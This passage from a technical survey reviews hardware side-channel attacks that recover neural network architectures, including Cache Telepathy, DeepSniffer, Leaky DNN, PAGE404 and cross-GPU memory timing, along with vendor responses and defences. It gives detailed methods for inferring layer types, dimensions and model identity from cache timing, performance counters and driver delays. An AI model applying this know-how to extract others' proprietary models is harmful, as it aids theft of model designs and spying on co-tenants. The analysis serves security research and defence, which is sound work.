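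The second row assumes that filters are square, so K must be 256 times a square number. A 2 × 2 filter would give 1,024 and a 4 × 4 filter 4,096, both far outside the range, so the filter is 3 × 3 and K is 2,304. The layer has 256 × 2,304 = 589,824 weights, not counting biases. M doesn't affect this number, because the layer applies the same filters at every position. If each short pass took 63% as long as a full one, M would be about 1,157, which suggests a 34 × 34 image. Repeating this for every layer and adding up the weights would give the network's parameter count.

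Yan and colleagues' own measurements were often less precise, but they could use neighbouring layers to narrow the possibilities. For one layer of ResNet-50, they could only place K between 68 and 384, but they had measured 118 filters in the layer before it. A 2 × 2 filter would need a K of about 472, which is above that range, so the filter had to be 1 × 1. They then rounded the layer's measured N to the nearest multiple of 64 and got 512 filters.

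### Details that the trace leaves open

Pooling layers shrink an image by summarising small squares of it, and a convolutional layer can shrink it by moving its filters more than one position at a time (a larger stride). Both have the same effect on the next GEMM. In ResNet-50, M fell from a measured 3,072 to between 524 and 1,536. Only halving the image's height and width fits that range, giving 768 (the true value was 784), but the observer can't tell whether pooling or stride caused it. Filters that aren't square add candidates, because a 2 × 4 filter looks the same as a 1 × 8 filter.

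ResNet also has shortcuts, which add an earlier layer's output to a later layer's. The extra addition lengthens the pause between two GEMMs, and the two outputs must have matching dimensions. These clues were enough to reconstruct the connections in the first of ResNet-50's four types of module. In the third and fourth, the matrices were too small for the pauses to reveal the shortcuts.

The batch size is easier to find because the software ran a separate GEMM for each image in a convolutional layer, and the observer could count consecutive GEMMs with the same pattern. The trace contains no information about the weight values, because the number of blocks depends only on the dimensions.

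### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Cache Telepathy tested two well-known image networks on a four-core workstation, running each on a single thread. The tests used OpenBLAS and Intel's closed-source library, MKL, after the researchers worked out MKL's loops and block sizes from the compiled program.

Cache Telepathy measures success by the number of designs that remain possible. For each convolutional layer, it allows 32 filter counts (multiples of 64 up to 2,048) and 11 filter sizes, or 352 combinations. It counts five distinct kinds of convolutional layer in VGG-16, which gives 352^5, or about 5.4 × 10^12, designs. The count for ResNet-50 also includes the possible connections between layers.

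| Library and technique | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5.4 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^46 |
| OpenBLAS, Flush+Reload | 16 | 512 |
| OpenBLAS, Prime+Probe | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10^15 |

MKL multiplies small matrices in a single loop without first copying blocks, so Prime+Probe could extract little information about them. Most of the remaining uncertainty about ResNet-50 came from one module with small matrices. Excluding that module reduces the number of candidates from 5.7 × 10^15 to 41,472.

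An attacker who wanted to copy the network would still have to train the remaining candidates to find the best match. Yan and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $2,000 for the 16 versions of VGG-16 and $74,000 for the 512 versions of ResNet-50, assuming two GPU-days per version at $3 per hour.

The number of possible designs before the attack depends heavily on what the researchers chose to count. A 2018 preprint of *Cache Telepathy* started from more than 10^35 designs for VGG and also ended with 16. The 2020 figures assume that the attacker already knows the number and types of layers, and they count repeated layers only once. The final numbers also depend on the multiples-of-64 rule, which both networks follow. If a layer had 100 filters, the strips would correctly place the number between 97 and 120, but rounding to a multiple of 64 would give the wrong number. Yan and colleagues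 did not test a network with an unusual design.

The attack also requires the two programs to share a last-level cache. Some Intel processors can reserve separate parts of the cache for different programs, which blocks the interference.

### Other timing attacks on CPUs

Coarser timing reveals much less. Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018), in *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, estimated the number of layers from only the total time a network took to answer. They had to search for the rest of the design by training substitutes. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, used Flush+Reload to detect calls to shared library functions. According to Yan and colleagues, this gives the number and types of layers but not their dimensions.

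Cache Telepathy has become harder to use. Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) point out in *DNN Latency Sequencing* that the attack works only on models that use a known GEMM library, and that newer Intel Xeon processors have a non-inclusive last-level cache. In the older, inclusive design, the shared last-level cache had to hold a copy of everything in a core's private cache, so displacing data from the shared cache removed it from both. In the newer design, a core can keep a private copy that the observer can't displace as easily. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCache*, extended cache attacks to models compiled into standalone programs, using both the private and shared caches.

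Park and colleagues attacked a network inside an Intel SGX enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects even from the operating system. Their observer controls the host machine, as a cloud provider would. It can't read the enclave, but it can interrupt the program after almost every instruction and time each step.

The time of a single step gives almost no information, because most instructions take similar times. The attack therefore uses a neural network trained to recognise library functions from sequences of step times. The order of the functions reveals the types of layers. A second model follows the path through each function and counts how often its loops repeat. In a fully connected layer, for example, one loop runs once per output, so its count is the layer's width.

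They trained the method on 300 randomly generated networks and tested it on 100 others, averaging 50 runs of each test network. On average, they recovered 97.3% of the architecture details with the Darknet library, 96.4% with TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% with ONNX Runtime. Random networks test the recovery of unknown designs better than two famous networks do, although these all followed the same 24 layer templates. With Darknet, the method found the number of filters in 96% of cases but the size of pooling windows in only 71%. It also identified every layer type in LeNet and VGG-7, two small published networks that didn't fit the templates.

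The observer must know the exact library version and be able to run the model repeatedly. Intel's AEX-Notify defence disrupts this kind of stepping, but most frameworks for writing enclave programs don't support it yet. Other researchers have stepped through programs in AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines, and Park and colleagues expect their method to work there too.

An unprivileged observer can still succeed if the software is less optimised. In *ZKCache*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Prime+Probe on programs that produce zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it ran a particular model without revealing the model. These programs compute a convolution one filter and one position at a time instead of merging the work into an efficient GEMM, so the observer can infer the number of filters from repeated sweeps across the image.

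From single recordings of VGG16 and ResNet-18, Deng and colleagues identified 98.6% of operation types and 93.2% of layer settings. Using only the duration of each operation, they identified 58.2% and 36.4%. The attack matches each operation against a database of previously measured configurations, which covered 92 to 97% of those in the test networks. It can't identify a layer configuration that isn't in the database, so an unusual design would lower its accuracy. In one test, padding similar layers to the same size cut the share of correctly identified settings from 92.7% to 24.6% and added 53% overhead to the proof.

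### What carries over to GPUs

GPU libraries also divide a GEMM into blocks, or tiles, whose number depends on the matrix dimensions. The counting argument applies beyond image networks. If OpenBLAS ran a transformer layer with 4,096 outputs along N, it would copy 171 strips, and that count would narrow the width to between 4,081 and 4,104.

Separating the dimensions is harder on a GPU, which processes many tiles at once. In Yan and colleagues' tests, one thread worked through the blocks in order, and different functions marked the different loops. With tiles of 128 tokens by 256 outputs, a GEMM with 512 tokens and 4,096 outputs has 64 tiles, but so does one with 1,024 tokens and 2,048 outputs. The tile count therefore constrains the product of M and N, while K affects how long each tile takes. The observer also needs to know the tile size, which NVIDIA's libraries choose from many options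 depending on the matrix and the GPU.

None of these CPU attacks measures activity inside a GPU. An operator might be able to step through the CPU code that launches a customer's kernels, but Park and colleagues tested only models that ran entirely on the CPU. Rakin, writing in Computer Architecture Today, expects that recovering architectures from newer GPUs will require new methods. Researchers have already timed interference between customers on a shared GPU and inferred matrix sizes from GPU performance counters.

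## DeepSniffer: layer sequence from kernel times and memory traffic

Cache Telepathy works out a layer's dimensions first and uses them to identify the layer. That order is harder to follow on a GPU, because GPU software can compute a convolution in several ways and only some of them are ordinary matrix multiplications. In *DeepSniffer*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2020) identify the layer types first, then the connections between layers, and estimate the dimensions last. They tested this on image networks outside their training data.

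### Five measurements per kernel

Hu and colleagues assume an attacker with physical access to a device, such as a car's computer, who can monitor the connections between the GPU, its memory and the CPU. The method uses five numbers for each kernel:

- its duration
- the bytes it reads from GPU memory
- the bytes it writes to GPU memory
- the ratio of its input to its output, where the input is whatever the previous kernel wrote
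- how many kernels back the observer has to go to find the earliest one whose output it uses

An attacker needs memory addresses to get the last number, and a probe on the memory bus can read them even if the data is encrypted. An attacker who picks up only electromagnetic emissions gets the other four.

In their experiments, Hu and colleagues read durations and data volumes from the performance counters of an NVIDIA K40 GPU instead of attaching a probe. The results therefore apply directly to an observer who can read the counters, but they don't show that a probe could collect such clean data.

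### Labelling kernels as layers

A layer may run as one kernel or several, and two convolutional layers in the same network may use different kernels. Kernels from different layers can also look alike. For example, batch normalisation rescales activations and ReLU replaces negative ones with zero, so both write as many numbers as they receive. When Hu and colleagues classified each kernel in isolation, they misclassified about 30% on average and more than half in deeper networks.

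DeepSniffer infers layers from kernels using the same technique that speech recognition software uses to infer sounds from short slices of a recording. One sound may last for two slices or ten, and some sounds are hard to tell apart in isolation, but the software can usually identify them from the sounds around them.

An LSTM, a type of neural network, processes the kernels in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. For each kernel, it gives a probability for each of seven layer types: convolution, fully connected, batch normalisation, ReLU, pooling, addition and concatenation. A decoder then searches for the most probable sequence of layers and merges repeated labels, so "convolution, convolution, normalisation, ReLU" becomes "convolution, normalisation, ReLU". When two separate layers have the same type, a blank label between them stops the decoder from merging them.

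To train the LSTM, the researchers need the correct order of layers in each example network, but they don't have to mark which kernels belong to which layer. Training minimises this quantity:

cost = −log P(correct layer sequence | kernel measurements)

P is the sum of the probabilities of every way of matching kernels to layers that gives the correct layer sequence. This technique is called connectionist temporal classification.

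Context helps because designers follow conventions. For example, normalisation often comes between a convolution and a ReLU, and a fully connected layer rarely follows a convolution directly. Using context cut the error rate to about a third. InferNet's summary loses this information because it discards the order of the kernels.

### Tests on unseen networks

Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random image networks with varied connections and dimensions, and used 80% for training and the rest for validation. They then tested the method on well-known networks. The error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the predicted sequence, divided by the number of layers in the true sequence.

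| Network | Memory addresses available | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | 0.020 |
| VGG-19 | No | 0.017 |
| ResNet-34 | Yes | 0.040 |
| ResNet-101 | Yes | 0.067 |
| ResNet-152 | Yes | 0.068 |
| NASNet-Large | Yes | 0.144 |

NASNet, designed by an automated search, has the most complicated connections of the six. Adding 5% to 30% random noise to the measurements raised the average error rate from 0.08 to 0.16.

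These networks were new arrangements of familiar layers. DeepSniffer has no label for attention, so an observer would have to retrain it before using it on a transformer.

### Connections from data flow

During inference, activations are the only data that the GPU writes to memory and later reads back, so if a layer reads an address that an earlier layer wrote to, the two must be connected. DeepSniffer compares each layer's reads with the writes of all earlier layers. It needs only part of the traffic, because a single shared address is enough to reveal a connection.

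Caches could hide some of this traffic, but the layers where branches meet read much of their input from GPU memory. More than 98% of reads in addition layers and more than half in concatenation layers miss the cache. An observer who can't see memory addresses has to assume that the layers form a simple chain.

### From data volumes to dimensions

ReLU kernels miss the cache on more than 98% of their reads, so the volume they read from memory is close to the size of their input. That size is also the output size of the layer before and the input size of the layer after. A convolutional layer's output size is height × width × channels, with one channel per filter.

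The table shows Hu and colleagues' estimates for ResNet-18, all within 1% of the true values. The last column, calculated for this report, shows a different network that fits the estimates equally well.

| Estimated activations | ResNet-18 | Narrower network |
|---|---|---|
| 803,008 | 112 × 112, 64 channels | 224 × 224, 16 channels |
| 200,968 | 56 × 56, 64 channels | 112 × 112, 16 channels |
| 100,544 | 28 × 28, 128 channels | 56 × 56, 32 channels |
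| 50,368 | 14 × 14, 256 channels | 28 × 28, 64 channels |
| 25,280 | 7 × 7, 512 channels | 14 × 14, 128 channels |

In the second row, ResNet-18 has 56 × 56 × 64 = 200,704 activations, the same number as a network with 112 × 112 × 16. A 3 × 3 convolution from 64 channels to 64 has 36,864 weights, while one from 16 channels to 16 has 2,304. An observer who chose the wrong column would therefore underestimate the weights in these layers by a factor of 16. The filter size is also uncertain, since a 5 × 5 filter with a wider border of zeros produces an output of the same size as a 3 × 3 filter.

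Hu and colleagues narrow the options by assuming that images are square and filters move one position at a time. The second assumption is wrong for ResNet-18's first layer, where filters move two positions, and would favour 224 × 224 with 16 channels. The researchers picked four sets of dimensions at random from those that fit, without trying to find the exact ones, and all four differed from the real network. They then trained substitute networks with these designs and altered images to fool them. The altered images still made the real ResNet-18 give the chosen wrong answer in 75.9% of cases, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% for images made with substitutes from other families.

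A convolution's own measurements contain more information about its channels. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) trained a model on about 50,000 profiles of single convolutions. The model's relative errors for input and output channels added up to about 4% on large images when it used duration and memory traffic, and to 16% when it used duration alone. It did not estimate the filter size.

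### When data movement is a stable signal

*Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) traces the signals used in DeepSniffer and similar attacks to a single cause, data movement. A layer's type and dimensions largely determine how much data its kernels fetch and store. Moving that data takes time, so a kernel's duration reflects some of the same information.

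A useful measurement differs between layers but stays the same when a layer runs again. Wang and colleagues measure both kinds of variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean, and combine them into a score:

effectiveness = variation between layers ÷ variation between runs

The experiment ran a small image network ten times on a GPU with unified memory, which lets the GPU fetch data from the server's main memory when a kernel first needs it.

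| Measurement | Variation between layers | Variation between runs | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to the GPU's L2 cache | 1.55 | 0.0017 | 873 |
| Data fetched from main memory | 3.55 | 0.0081 | 437 |
| Kernel duration | 1.81 | 0.11 | 17 |
| Writes to GPU memory | 1.56 | 0.22 | 7 |
| Reads from GPU memory | 1.34 | 0.51 | 3 |

DeepSniffer's three basic measurements are the last three in the table. Under unified memory, kernel durations vary because they include the wait for data from main memory, and some of that data goes straight into the cache without being counted as a read from GPU memory. Programs more commonly copy the weights to the GPU before the first kernel runs. Wang and colleagues argue that duration and traffic are stable in that case, but they reported scores only for unified memory.

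Unified memory also creates a new signal. The GPU fetches a convolutional layer's weights when the layer first runs, so the amount of data fetched almost equals the size of the weights. Adding this up over all layers would give an estimate of the parameter count, which the activations in the ResNet-18 example could not provide. Normalisation and ReLU layers fetch almost nothing, so these fetches can't distinguish them. Wang and colleagues combined the fetches with cache traffic and recovered layer sequences with about 95% accuracy. Like Hu and colleagues, they used performance counters instead of a probe.

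### Fused kernels and compiled graphs

Compilers often fuse small steps such as normalisation and ReLU into the preceding convolution to reduce memory traffic. This removes the separate ReLU kernels, so DeepSniffer loses the measurements it uses to estimate dimensions.

Li and colleagues retrained DeepSniffer's labelling method on fused networks to test a defence that disguises a network's trace. They generated 6,000 random networks for each of two image sizes and labelled only the layers that remain visible after fusion. For the larger images, the error rate on held-out random networks was 0.18 to 0.30 with duration alone, 0.03 to 0.04 with memory traffic added, and below 0.005 with cache counters as well. But the versions without cache counters performed poorly on VGG-19, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2. The method can therefore work on fused networks, but its accuracy on random networks doesn't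 always carry over to the networks people use.

Compilers leave many operations in language models unfused. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* reports 21 kernels per layer in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B after compilation with PyTorch, more than in the company's older models. Newer designs add small operations, such as choosing the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer, and the compiler leaves many of them separate. The kernel order still closely follows the model's mathematical description.

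Attention is an exception because FlashAttention, a widely used implementation, combines its two matrix multiplications and the step between them into one kernel and never writes the large intermediate matrix to GPU memory. The observer cannot measure the two multiplications separately, but can use the attention kernel as a marker that appears once per layer in the forward pass.

Many serving systems also use CUDA Graphs, which record a sequence of kernels and replay it with a single command. *Ada-MK* (2026), a paper on kernel fusion, explains that this reduces launch overhead without fusing the operations, so the kernels still run separately on the GPU. Hu and colleagues' attacker would have trouble timing them, because the method relies on messages between the CPU and GPU when each kernel starts and finishes. NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Systems can still show the individual kernels in a graph,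 according to a reply to lvcunchi's forum question *Nsight System Profiling two CUDA python(i.e. Pytorch) processes using the same GPU*. NVIDIA's release announcement *Nsight Systems 2025.6.1* describes a new option to trace the entire system instead of one program and the processes it starts.

Megakernels are a more serious obstacle because they leave no sequence of kernels to label. Cheng and colleagues report that their megakernel compiler makes language models run up to 1.7 times as fast as existing serving systems, so developers have a reason to adopt it. The compiler also merges communication between GPUs into the same kernel. But PyTorch and JAX can't build megakernels on their own, and most systems still run a separate kernel for each operation.

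### Overlapping communication in training

Large training runs use many GPUs, which exchange data while they compute. *Chopper* (Kurzynski, Aga and Wu, 2025) traced the training of Llama-3-8B on eight AMD MI300X GPUs. Each GPU stored an eighth of every layer, fetched the other seven eighths from the other GPUs shortly before using the layer, and deleted them afterwards. The run used FlashAttention but no compiler fusion.

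Communication slows down computation that runs at the same time. In the backward pass, one matrix multiplication took 15% to 20% less time than usual on the few GPUs where almost no communication overlapped with it. Two normalisation steps with identical computations took different amounts of time because only one overlapped with communication. A newer version of the training software also raised the GPUs' clock speed by about 20%, which made kernels faster for the same model. These differences are systematic, unlike the random noise that Hu and colleagues tested, so averaging many measurements from one GPU would not remove them.

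Measuring data volumes is also difficult because reading performance counters forces the kernels to run one at a time, which removes the overlap and invalidates the durations. Kurzynski and colleagues recorded timing and counters in separate runs and matched them using labels in the training program. An outside observer would have to match them without the labels.

### What repetition still reveals

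An observer can still count layers by counting repeats of the kernel sequence, even if individual kernel durations are unreliable. Llama-3-8B should show 32 repeats in the forward pass and 32 in the backward pass. Because the layers have the same structure, the observer can also study one and apply the result to the rest.

Changes in kernel duration give information about the training settings. Kurzynski and colleagues found that matrix multiplication time grows with batch size × sequence length, while forward-pass attention time grows with batch size × sequence length². If the customer halves the batch size and doubles the sequence length, matrix multiplications should take about as long as before and forward attention about twice as long. The backward pass is less predictable. Its attention kernel ran faster with a batch of two than with a batch of one, despite doing more arithmetic. The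 weight update took the same time across all these settings because its duration depends on the number of parameters.

Communication between GPUs could also reveal the model's size. A layer of Llama-3-8B has about 218 million parameters, or 436 MB at two bytes each. An observer who saw the GPUs assemble 436 MB for each of 32 layers could estimate 7.0 billion parameters. Most of the remaining billion are in the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The observer would have to know the number of bytes, because communication time is a poor substitute. Median communication time grew with batch size and sequence length even though the amount of data stayed the same. Kurzynski and colleagues did not try to infer the model's size this way.

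Repetition does not reveal a layer's width. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have the same design with different dimensions, so the order of their kernels doesn't distinguish them. The volume of weights is more useful, but taking the square root of a matrix's weight count gives the wrong width if the matrix isn't square. In Qwen3-4B, the matrix at the end of the attention step is 4,096 × 2,560, which is 10.5 million weights. The square root of that count is 3,238, but the model's width is 2,560.

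## Leaky DNN and later attacks between customers sharing hardware

DeepSniffer's measurements came from performance counters on a GPU that the researchers controlled. A customer sharing a GPU controls only their own program and must infer details of a neighbour's network from how the two jobs affect each other. In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues described what they believe were the first general attacks of this kind on GPUs.

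### Three readings open to an ordinary user

In 2018, an ordinary user of an NVIDIA GPU could take three useful readings without special permission:

- the amount of free memory on the GPU
- the performance counters for the user's own kernels
- the time that the user's own operations took

Free memory reflects the neighbour's behaviour directly, because it falls whenever any program on the GPU reserves some. The counters are less direct, because a program could read them only for its own kernels. Its count of cache misses still rose when a neighbour's data displaced the program's data from a shared cache.

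These readings are much coarser than the cache timing in Cache Telepathy. Thousands of threads share a GPU's small caches at once, so an observer can't tell which operation displaced a given piece of data. Naghibijouybari and colleagues therefore relied on totals, such as the number of cache misses during a kernel.

They tested the memory reading on a web browser, which uses the GPU to draw pages. They recorded the sequence of allocations as each page loaded, taking up to 16,000 readings per second. A classifier then identified the site from among 200 with about 90% precision. Precision fell to 59% with the browser's default settings, which leave more of the drawing to the CPU.

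The researchers also tested how coarse the readings had to be before the attack failed. With only two readings per second, a retrained classifier still reached about 40% precision on 50 sites, compared with 2% for guessing. Rounding the amounts to multiples of 8 MB reduced precision far more, to about 7%. Slow memory readings can therefore keep some of the information in fast ones if the amounts are exact. Neural networks may behave differently because a web page requests memory in many small pieces, while vLLM and similar engines reserve most of it in one step.

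### One layer's width from counters

For the neural network test, Naghibijouybari and colleagues switched from memory readings to counters. The neighbour was a small benchmark program that trains a network by backpropagation, and its input layer had between 64 and 65,536 neurons. The observer's program ran at the same time on the same processors and recorded its own counters after each of 100 short kernels.

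The number of weights after the input layer grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so a larger input layer causes more memory traffic and more competition for the caches. The most informative counters included writes to GPU memory, cache misses and the reasons instructions stalled. Using these counters, a classifier identified the size of the input layer with 88.6% precision.

The experiment recovered one dimension of one simple program, although the paper presents this as recovering the internal structure of a neural network. Every size in the test also appeared in the training data, so the classifier was choosing from a list of known sizes. The experiment did not cover the number or types of layers.

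### Leaky DNN and the cost of switching

In that test, the two programs ran on the GPU simultaneously, which requires an NVIDIA feature called Multi-Process Service (MPS). By default, the hardware switches between programs, giving each one the whole GPU for a short time slice, as Kim, Lim and colleagues explain in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026).

*Leaky DNN* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gets its signal from these switches. At each one, the GPU saves the state of one program and restores the state of the other. While a program is paused, the other may also displace its data from the caches, which makes the paused program's next kernel run more slowly when it resumes. The slowdown depends on what the other program did. For example, a convolution over a large image moves far more data than a ReLU on a small one.

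A co-tenant that repeatedly runs the same small kernel therefore records a series of penalties that tracks the neighbour's progress through its network. Wei and colleagues did this while a neighbour trained a model, and used LSTMs, which DeepSniffer also relies on, to infer a description of the model from the penalties. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, switching can reveal the types and order of the layers and their input and output dimensions. This is far more than *Rendered Insecure* recovered, and the attacker needs no physical access to the machine.

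An observer gets less detail when more of the neighbour's kernels run between two switches. In the earlier example of Llama-3.2-1B on an H100, about 86,000 kernels run per second. If the neighbour held the GPU for two milliseconds at a time, about 170 kernels would run between the observer's measurements. That is one and a half passes through the model, so the observer couldn't make out individual layers. Training with large batches has longer kernels, so it's an easier target than fast inference.

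### NVIDIA restricts the counters

Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publication. In a November security notice, NVIDIA (2018) confirmed that the counters exposed a side channel that might let a user access data from other applications. The company rated the severity as low, at 2.2 out of 10, and noted that an attacker needs local access to the machine.

Driver updates in early 2019 introduced the fix as an option. PC Perspective's *GeForce Driver Updates Contain Security Fixes* (2019) reported that administrators could now close the counters to other users, but that the drivers left them open by default. The default has since changed. In *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, a 2026 help page from the GPU cloud company Crusoe, Kambli writes that NVIDIA's drivers normally restrict access to administrators. NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*,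 the page explaining the resulting error message, still cites *Rendered Insecure* as the reason for the restriction.

The restriction stopped co-tenants from reading the counters, but whoever administers the machine still can. When several customers run containers (isolated packages of software) on one server, they share the host's driver, and the host's administrator, usually the operator, decides who may read the counters. On other services, the customer is the administrator. Kambli's instructions for reopening the counters require administrator rights on the rented machine because they involve changing the driver's configuration.

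Starting with version R610, NVIDIA's drivers let an administrator grant more limited access, with one permission that covers only the user's own work and another that covers the whole GPU. The narrower permission may not be safe on a shared GPU, because the program in *Rendered Insecure* also read only its own counters. NVIDIA says an administrator can't limit these permissions to particular GPUs in a server, although users can profile only GPUs they already have access to.

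NVIDIA's notice covers the counters but not the other two readings in *Rendered Insecure*, free memory and timing. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later found that ordinary users could read the utilisation of the GPU's video encoders and decoders through NVML, NVIDIA's status interface, and used these readings to spy on other programs under MPS. Neural networks don't normally use the video hardware, so the attack reveals little about them, but it shows that routine telemetry isn't always reserved for the operator.

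### Identifying models from time slices

Kim and colleagues returned to time-sliced GPUs but used no counters. Their observer runs a program that does almost nothing and takes a known amount of time. If the GPU switches to a neighbour before the program finishes, the program takes longer, and the extra time shows how long the neighbour held the GPU. The program barely uses the caches or memory, so the measurement doesn't depend on competition for them.

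Repeated measurements record how the neighbour uses the GPU over time. This pattern differs between models because they train at different speeds. Kim and colleagues recorded 20 image models during training on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Their classifier identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.4%. The score was almost the same for two sets of training images (94.8% and 94.0%), so the classifier did not depend on a particular dataset.

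Additional jobs on the GPU made the task harder. The average score was 85.9% with a fixed number of background jobs. When the number varied, the score fell as low as 50.2%, still well above the 5% expected from guessing among 20 models. A busy shared GPU therefore gives a customer some protection, but not much if the load is steady.

Unlike Leaky DNN, this attack performs closed-set identification, choosing among known candidates. Its signal is similar to NVML's utilisation reading, which also reflects how busy the GPU is but averages over many time slices.

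### Delays that cross hardware partitions

NVIDIA's strongest protection for customers who share a GPU is Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides the chip into partitions, each with its own processors and memory, so customers in different partitions don't take turns on the same processors. But they can still share other parts of the machine, including the driver.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two leaks of this kind in the GH200, an NVIDIA module that combines a CPU and a GPU. Programs on its GPU can directly access data in the CPU's memory. Hardware counters count these accesses, and when a program has accessed a region often enough, the driver moves the relevant 64 KB page to the GPU's own memory. These counters are separate from the performance counters that NVIDIA restricted, and users don't read them. A program can only detect that its page has moved,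 because access becomes faster.

One leak arises because all partitions share the GPU's 256 of these counters. If a neighbour's program accesses enough other regions, it takes over the observer's counter, and the observer's page doesn't move when it should. By checking whether the page moved, the researchers identified with about 94% accuracy which of ten small programs a neighbour was running. They first had to change how those programs reserve memory, because the leak affects only programs whose data is in the CPU's memory.

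The other leak comes from the driver, which handles requests from all partitions. When a neighbour launches a kernel or reserves memory, the driver may have to finish that work before it moves the observer's page. The pattern of these delays shows when the neighbour is interacting with the driver. Some operations on the CPU's memory also hold up the driver, so the leak can occur even when the neighbour isn't using the GPU.

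| What the neighbour ran | Number of choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, training and test data from the same cloud | 20 | 94% |
| Language models, training and test data from different clouds | 20 | 72% |
| Sample GPU programs | 25 | 94% |
| Benchmark programs that use only the CPU | 25 | 89% |

The 20 language models were small, from DistilGPT2 to a Falcon model with 3 billion parameters. For the test across clouds, Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained a classifier on recordings from CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on recordings from Lambda, a commercial one. Both clouds used GH200 modules, but different versions of the driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software. The 72% accuracy is far above the 5% expected from guessing. Few studies in this field test their methods on another provider's machines.

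The drop from 94% to 72% suggests that part of the fingerprint comes from the machine or its software rather than the model, although the two tests also used different classifiers. The result for the second cloud may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers standardised the measurements separately on each machine. This requires a collection of recordings from the target, which an attacker who has just arrived on a server wouldn't have.

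In the test across clouds, the classifier recognised the models mainly by how they load. Its inputs included when the burst of activity at start-up begins, how active the program is afterwards, and how many regions of memory it uses. An observer who arrives after the model has loaded would miss this burst, and a production server may have loaded its model weeks earlier. The features also don't reveal the model's layers or dimensions.

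Nazaraliyev and colleagues also estimated how much text a model had processed. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, their estimate was off by 4.6 tokens on average over prompts and answers of up to about 150 tokens. They based it on the burst of driver activity when the program shut down after answering. A serving engine wouldn't produce this burst because it stays running between requests. Their set-up was also unusually slow, taking up to 40 seconds to output 128 tokens, which made the differences easier to measure.

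NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It argues that the leaked information is coarse and that customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, the fast connection between its chips. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require shared NVLink. The objection about coarseness is harder to dismiss, since the reviewers who accepted the paper wrote that recovering a model's inputs or outputs would have made it stronger. They also wrote that the attacks might not work on other system architectures.

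Modules other than the GH200 also leak information between partitions. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite work from 2023 which showed that MIG partitions share a cache for address translations. They also cite *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026), which found that some information still crosses between separate cache partitions when programs use memory barriers, instructions that control the order of memory operations. *MIGraine* (Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, 2026) found a leak through page faults, which occur when a program needs data that isn't yet in the GPU's memory. This leak persists even when each partition is a separate virtual GPU and each customer has their own driver.

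### Customers on separate GPUs

Many customers rent one whole GPU in a server that has several. Their jobs share no processors, caches or GPU memory, but transfers between the GPUs and the server's main memory may pass through the same memory controller. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that a customer on one GPU can detect another GPU's transfers by timing their own reads from main memory.

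The delay depends mainly on how many different pages of main memory the neighbour touches. In one test, the neighbour always moved 4 GB per second. The observer's reads took about as long as with an idle neighbour when this traffic kept reusing a small region, but about 80 nanoseconds longer when it was spread over a large one. The observer could distinguish the two cases perfectly.

The likely cause is address translation. Before a GPU can access main memory, a unit called the IOMMU looks up where the data is. It caches recent translations, but a job that touches many pages needs more than the small cache can hold, so the unit has to read its tables from main memory. Those reads compete with the observer's. The signal disappeared when Song and colleagues turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned the unit back on.

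The delay grows with the amount of main memory the neighbour accesses, but only up to about 24 MB. The weights of even a small language model take up hundreds of megabytes, so the signal is a poor measure of model size. Song and colleagues instead used it to measure how long the neighbour was busy. For five language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the length of each busy period ranked answers by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). If a model's refusals were consistently shorter than its answers, the length of the busy period also revealed whether the model had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%.

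The attack works only if the neighbour sends data to main memory continuously, as it might when a model is too large for its GPU. Even then, it failed for about a third of newly started jobs because the observer couldn't separate one request from the next. A production system using vLLM and LMCache, which stores KV cache data outside the GPU, sent data in short bursts and did not leak a detectable signal.

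An operator can prevent this leak by placing customers on different memory controllers. In a server with two processors, each with its own memory, a neighbour delayed the observer's reads by hundreds of nanoseconds when they shared a controller, but changed read times by less than one nanosecond when they used different ones.

### What an operator can measure directly

The delays in *PAGE404* occur because the driver is busy with a neighbour's kernel launches and memory requests. An operator who manages the driver could log those events directly instead of inferring them from delays. The log would give the exact time of each launch, while a co-tenant sees only a delay that several events could have caused. Nazaraliyev and colleagues themselves modified NVIDIA's open-source driver to study how it moves pages.

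Operators may not keep such a log, and routine telemetry doesn't include one. Someone would have to write the logging software, run it on every server and store the results. This is possible only if the operator manages the driver, but a customer who rents a machine with administrator rights may manage it instead.

An operator who did record kernel times could learn more than a model's architecture. *Telekine* (2020), a paper on protecting customers from cloud providers, describes an attack that used only the timing of a network's kernels to classify the images it was processing. *Telekine* also points out that proposed trusted execution environments for GPUs, which are meant to shield a customer's data from the provider, don't address such side channels. A customer could therefore reasonably object to an operator recording kernel times, even if only to check a model's size.

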